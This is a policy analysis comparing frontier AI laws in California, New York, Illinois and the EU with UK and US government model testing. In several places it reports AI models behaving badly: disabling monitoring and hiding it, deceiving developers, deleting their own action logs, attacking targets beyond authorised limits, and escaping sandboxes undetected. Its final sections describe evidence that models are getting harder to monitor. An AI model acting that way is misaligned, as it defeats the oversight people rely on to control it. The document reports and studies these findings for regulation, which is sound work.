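Before writing SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one of the bill's most disputed provisions as a "kill switch", which would have required a model and all its copies to be shut down completely if they became too risky. The bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. Newsom thought it too stringent and one-size-fits-all, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*.

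Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The government trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. But it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it, such as having independent experts test the models.

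SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. They also left out SB 1047's kill switch requirement and its provisions on developers' liability. A California Assembly committee analysis described the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

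### Who must disclose, and what the public sees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting the work into two training runs. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

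Most of the Act's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that used a powerful model internally and sold nothing might therefore not have to give the state a summary of that use. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change these definitions.

The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore covers loss of control, which Michael Cohen thought SB 1047 hardly did. But no provision mentions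 planning, and developers do not have to disclose what they rewarded in training or how long their agents work unsupervised.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. It has to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what the company does about them, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

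The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so one company could decide to add safeguards when a model evades monitoring in 1% of tests, while another could wait until it does so in half of them. However, a company must comply with the framework it has published, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

Developers must also publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The requirement covers releases to selected partners but not models kept within the company.

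Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it has chosen another "reasonable schedule". The law allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government, but it does not list these summaries among the documents they may share.

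All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the incidents on the Act's list involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if nobody was hurt, unless it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

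There is a good reason to leave out those evaluations, since a developer that had to file a report every time it provoked a model into deception might run fewer such tests. But these tests are also the most likely to reveal a dangerous planner before it does damage.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The Act forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal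 reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

This whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, though that law is less help if the company is doing something dangerous but legal.

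Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and failures to follow the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

### Following one test result

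Under California's law, a company does not have to report a model's deception as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to elicit deception. For example, testers might give a new model a computer that seems unwatched, and the model might switch off the monitoring software and hide what it did.

The company starts using the model internally a week later. The test result may reach the Office of Emergency Services in the next summary on internal use. If summaries go out at the end of each quarter, the office would receive it on 30 June, 86 days after the test. But the company decides whether the test belongs in its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and how much detail to include in the summary.

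On 3 May an engineer discovers that the model has done the same thing during ordinary programming work. Because this happened outside a test, the company may have to report it by 18 May, but it must first judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company might decide that the model was only trying to finish its task, as Anthropic concluded about early versions of Mythos Preview. Any report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The office must review the report, but the Act gives it no right to examine the model or its logs.

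The law's wording is less clear about a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as programming or hacking. This uncertainty matters for cases like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in 2026.

If the company releases the model on 20 June, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by that day. The public could then read about the test ten days before the office receives its confidential summary. If the company never releases the model, it never has to publish anything about the test.

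A safety researcher at the company could tell the Attorney General at any point if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken the Act. This is the only one of these routes that does not depend on the company's judgment.

### The first year

The public knows little about what developers filed in 2026 because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from 1 January 2027. The official reporting system was not ready in February 2026, and the Office of Emergency Services had only given developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The same article advised companies to decide for themselves what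 counts as "discovering" an incident, since they must report within 15 days of discovery and the law does not define the term.

Officials can check whether a developer has published its documents and compare an incident report with a whistleblower's account. They would need the developer's records to check whether a test produced the result given in a summary. The Act requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents but sets out no procedure for officials to ask for them.

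*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, reports that the risks became real within a year of Newsom signing SB 53, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues think California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports need attention first.

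They also name larger gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. It must also prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might cause very rapid progress. A developer could do all of that work with internal models, and by default the state receives a summary about those models four times a year.

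The state is at least acquiring some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But companies recruit from the same small group of people. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier proposed private regulators for AI, has joined OpenAI.

### How New York and Illinois differ

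New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She had complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amended law requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

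New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator that can write detailed rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes this rulemaking power, which could be important because SB 53 leaves much undefined. New York could, for instance, specify what a risk assessment summary must contain.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

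| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Companies state how far they used them | Companies state how far they used them | Annual audit |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The company pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials would still rely on the auditor for the most sensitive facts. Illinois's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably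 believe that an incident has occurred, which is clearer than California's rule. A second violation can cost $3 million.

### Can companies set their own standards?

Critics of SB 53 object that it lets the companies it regulates decide what counts as safe. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. A company under pressure from competitors can also relax its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

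Defenders reply that legislators cannot write good technical rules for a technology that changes so fast. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. Legislators writing a testing standard for agents in 2023 would have designed it for GPT-4, which had a far shorter time horizon than the leading models of 2026. Singer and colleagues add that disclosure gives governments the evidence they need to write better rules later.

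This is a good reason not to fix the tests in law, but a weaker reason to let companies alone check the results. California moved some way towards outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

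Audits also have limits. A company with a lax framework could pass the Illinois audit, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. TechNet, an industry group, objects that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This objection has some force while experts disagree about how to measure loss of control, but less for simple questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised before using a model internally.

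### The cost of state rules

Companies and investors complain that state laws burden the whole country. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that many state proposals impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and that these costs outweigh the local benefits. Courts can strike down state laws that place excessive burdens on trade between states. Adam Thierer warned Congress in his testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

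The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, whereas SB 53 applies to a few developers and places no duties on businesses that only use AI.

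SB 53 requires little that the leading developers were not already doing, since they had published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill but would have preferred a federal law, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The three states' laws share most of their definitions, and a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

The complaint is stronger where states' demands conflict. At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, gave an example from online safety: some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. The frontier AI laws have no obvious conflict of this kind, though one could arise as more states pass their own versions.

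### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then turned to an executive order, issued in December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous".

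The administration also lobbied states directly. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that was much like SB 53. The bill died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not displaced California's. By late November 2026 the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

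A federal statute could override state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 deals mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting, while the Illinois audit requirement falls under outside audits.

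Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. The outline leaves room for disputes about what counts as more protective. For example, New York's law requires faster incident reports than California's but has no whistleblower protection of its own, so a court's answer might depend on whether it compared single provisions or whole laws.

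## The European Union's powers to demand information and test models

Unlike California's law, the European Union's AI Act lets officials test a developer's model themselves and keep it off the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is responsible for this work. Developers of the most capable models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had sent companies questions but had not announced any tests or fines.

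### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could lead to serious harm across the EU. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is in this class by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. California also uses a cumulative count, but its threshold is ten times higher. The Commission's web page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the EU threshold as under review.

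*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can calculate training compute from its plans, so officials could hear of the model before training starts. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials would learn little about what the developer is training it to do. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold, but the Commission decides.

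The Commission can also place a smaller model in this class. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its size. They could cover a smaller model that someone has retrained into a capable planner, if officials find out about it. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

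### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial (red-team) tests. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model from theft and attack.

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left these duties on schedule. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

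Article 55 is brief, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter agree to assess four risks for each model: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they look for sources of risk, they must consider whether the model can work autonomously, plan over long horizons, recognise tests or evade oversight. The Code explicitly mentions planning, unlike California's law. However, signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk, much as developers do under California's law.

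Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Signatories may often need the second exception. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin.

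Under the Code, a signatory has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to another computer, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, and *Article 55* requires it to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. According to Christoph, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

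The difference may matter for outside testing, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. But Article 55 only requires the developer to evaluate its model, so Meta could argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

### From a complaint to a test

If a start-up in Lisbon builds an AI travel agent on an American developer's model and notices that the agent has begun deleting the logs of its own actions, the start-up can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). It can do so through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, which the Commission opened in July 2026. Suspicion could also arise from the developer's own incident report, a whistleblower, or an alert under Article 90 from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise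 the AI Office.

The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls these informal dialogues its "first tool of choice". If talks do not settle the matter, the Commission can demand documents under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). It could ask for the developer's test results and any other information it needs to judge compliance, such as records of what the developer rewarded in training. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers.

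If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission then issues a decision that states what access the developer must provide and by when. Access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and can extend to everything the developer's employees may use. Testers in the Lisbon case could run the travel agent with and without visible monitoring and compare its behaviour. They could also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

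The Commission can require the developer to turn off any logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train later models to pass. The model itself could still detect that it is being tested.

If the model turns out to be dangerous, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to fix it, restrict its sale in the EU or withdraw it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

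The process has no overall deadline, and a developer may replace the model before the testers finish. But in urgent cases the implementing regulation lets the Commission block a model's release as an interim measure, on initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. The measure would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep training the model and using it internally in the United States.

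### The first uses of the powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In some requests, the Commission asked developers of highly capable models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

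Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies specific questions about these incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that developers had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report does not give regulators information about incidents that the developer has not noticed.

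The November questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can test a model without first opening proceedings, so it could already have begun an evaluation if it found the replies inadequate.

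### Does the Act cover models that are not on sale?

The planned cases depend on a disputed point of law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the law regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, a model that escapes from a developer's laboratory in San Francisco is outside the Act, whatever damage it does. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but a company could reply that it intended only a sealed test.

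Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a broader interpretation from a Commission official, who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. This would cover the cases that cause the most concern. But the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an escape can hardly count as doing so.

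Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text supports this argument better, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and the introductory recitals state that systemic risks can arise along a model's "entire lifecycle" (European Union, 2024). The argument works well for a model that a company already sells in Europe and also uses in its own research, but less well for a prototype that nobody outside the company can buy.

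The recitals also address ordinary internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can count as placing a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that used its most powerful model only to write code in its Paris office might have to comply. It is harder to argue that the Act applies if all the staff using the model are in California, because the Act defines putting a system into service by its use in the Union. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

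The AI Act gives European officials the strongest access to a model once it is on sale in Europe. Before then, a developer has to notify them of a large model but may contest a demand to test it. Officials therefore cannot count on seeing a model while its developer is using it only internally, which is the period that most concerns critics of internal deployment.

### Does the Act cover agents?

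The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, but much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model. The July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly address this by having the AI Office supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include agents such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The Office's officials can enter the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. They can also order the company to preserve data, which could include the logs of an agent's actions.

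These inspection powers are of limited use against frontier developers because they cover only premises in the EU, and most leading developers train their models elsewhere. The AI Office can also enforce only the rules that apply to a given agent, and the most demanding rules, which cover high-risk systems, do not apply until December 2027. National authorities generally supervise agents that one company builds on another's model, so Portuguese officials would supervise the Lisbon start-up's travel agent while the AI Office investigated the underlying model.

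### Staff, cost and political pressure

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. The August requests on copyright alone went to more than 30 companies, which leaves about one enforcement worker per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports.

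Touzet suggests handling the shortage by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission can also hire outside experts and draw on the scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio. But under the regulation on evaluations, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know frontier models best have had one, so requiring strict independence would shrink an already small pool of experts.

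Uuk reports that Stuart Russell and others argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to check these claims, but it needs engineers and computers to do so.

Companies also bear costs, and legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems partly because they concluded that the rules had become a heavier burden than expected. The burden on companies is a weaker argument against the rules for systemic risk, because few companies can afford to train models above the threshold. The open letter argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The July amendments also let the AI Office recover its enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules.

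Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could also add to tensions between the EU and the United States, as Bloomberg notes. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Touzet and others who wrote to the Commission before August argued that the rules would lose credibility if it never imposed penalties. The Commission can ease the conflict by accepting binding promises from a developer instead of a fine, but it would need to test the model to know whether the developer had kept them.

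## Government testing in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have tested dozens of frontier models without a law that requires developers to provide them. A government body in each country relies on agreements with companies, which have let it test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Neither body can require access or stop a release.

### Two testing bodies

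The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's science and technology department. The government set it up in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI says that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and that its technical team had more than 30 researchers that May. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The UK government describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

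The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. Bennet's (2026) *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

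Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

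CAISI still does some public work. In October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for when an agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But without the reports on individual systems, outsiders cannot tell what CAISI has learned from its access.

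### What developers provide

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, as MeriTalk notes. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which helps testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

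AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In 2026 its staff looked for weaknesses in the monitors that frontier companies use internally. This gave officials some insight into internal deployment, which California's regulators learn about mainly from the companies' summaries. AISI has also agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute.

When a test reveals a danger, the testers tell the developer, who decides what to do. The UK government says that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence scientists also work closely with AISI.

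OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how pre-release access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's experts understand how the product worked. They later found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more analysis they built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. A less skilled team might have stopped there and reported that the product was safe.

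OpenAI had a strong reason to fix those flaws because they endangered its customers. A company has less reason to act on a finding that would delay a profitable model, and neither institute can force it to act. CAISI does not have the power to issue export control directives like the one that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC. Experts spent five months designing and securing the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier network, it had no weaknesses planted for a model to find. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra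 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours, though its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median cost was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

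Several conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that refuse such requests in the public versions, and nobody was defending the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but not that they could get in from outside or escape the notice of a competent security team. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

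Because the network belonged to the government, OpenAI could not have put this result in its own documents before AISI ran the test, or trained a model to pass it. The NCSC also knows how well British organisations protect themselves. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The agency told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI also warned that models anyone can download may have comparable abilities in 2027. A company's safeguards on its own models would not protect against those.

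The prime minister received the findings before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. By the time the public could read them, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests.

Zero Energy mainly tests misuse, since the researchers told the models to attack. It also measures whether models can pursue one goal for hours, forming and testing their own ideas about how to reach it, which matters for long-horizon agents. Another AISI test addressed loss of control more closely by checking whether a model would stay within the limits of a simulated security task or attack outside targets. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain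 how it 'thinks'*. GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits in its reasoning and went past them anyway. It did this far less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits.

### Models that are harder to monitor

People cannot follow every step of an agent that works for 15 hours, so companies often have a second AI model watch it. This monitor reads the agent's actions, and sometimes the reasoning the agent writes as it plans, and is meant to stop the agent before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May. The evidence came from AISI's tests of models before release, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

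One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model can do this much without writing anything down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning may miss an important part of its plan.

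Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it in ordinary use.

In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. This version still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The newest model in the study, whose maker AISI did not name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of the runs in which it tried. The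 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

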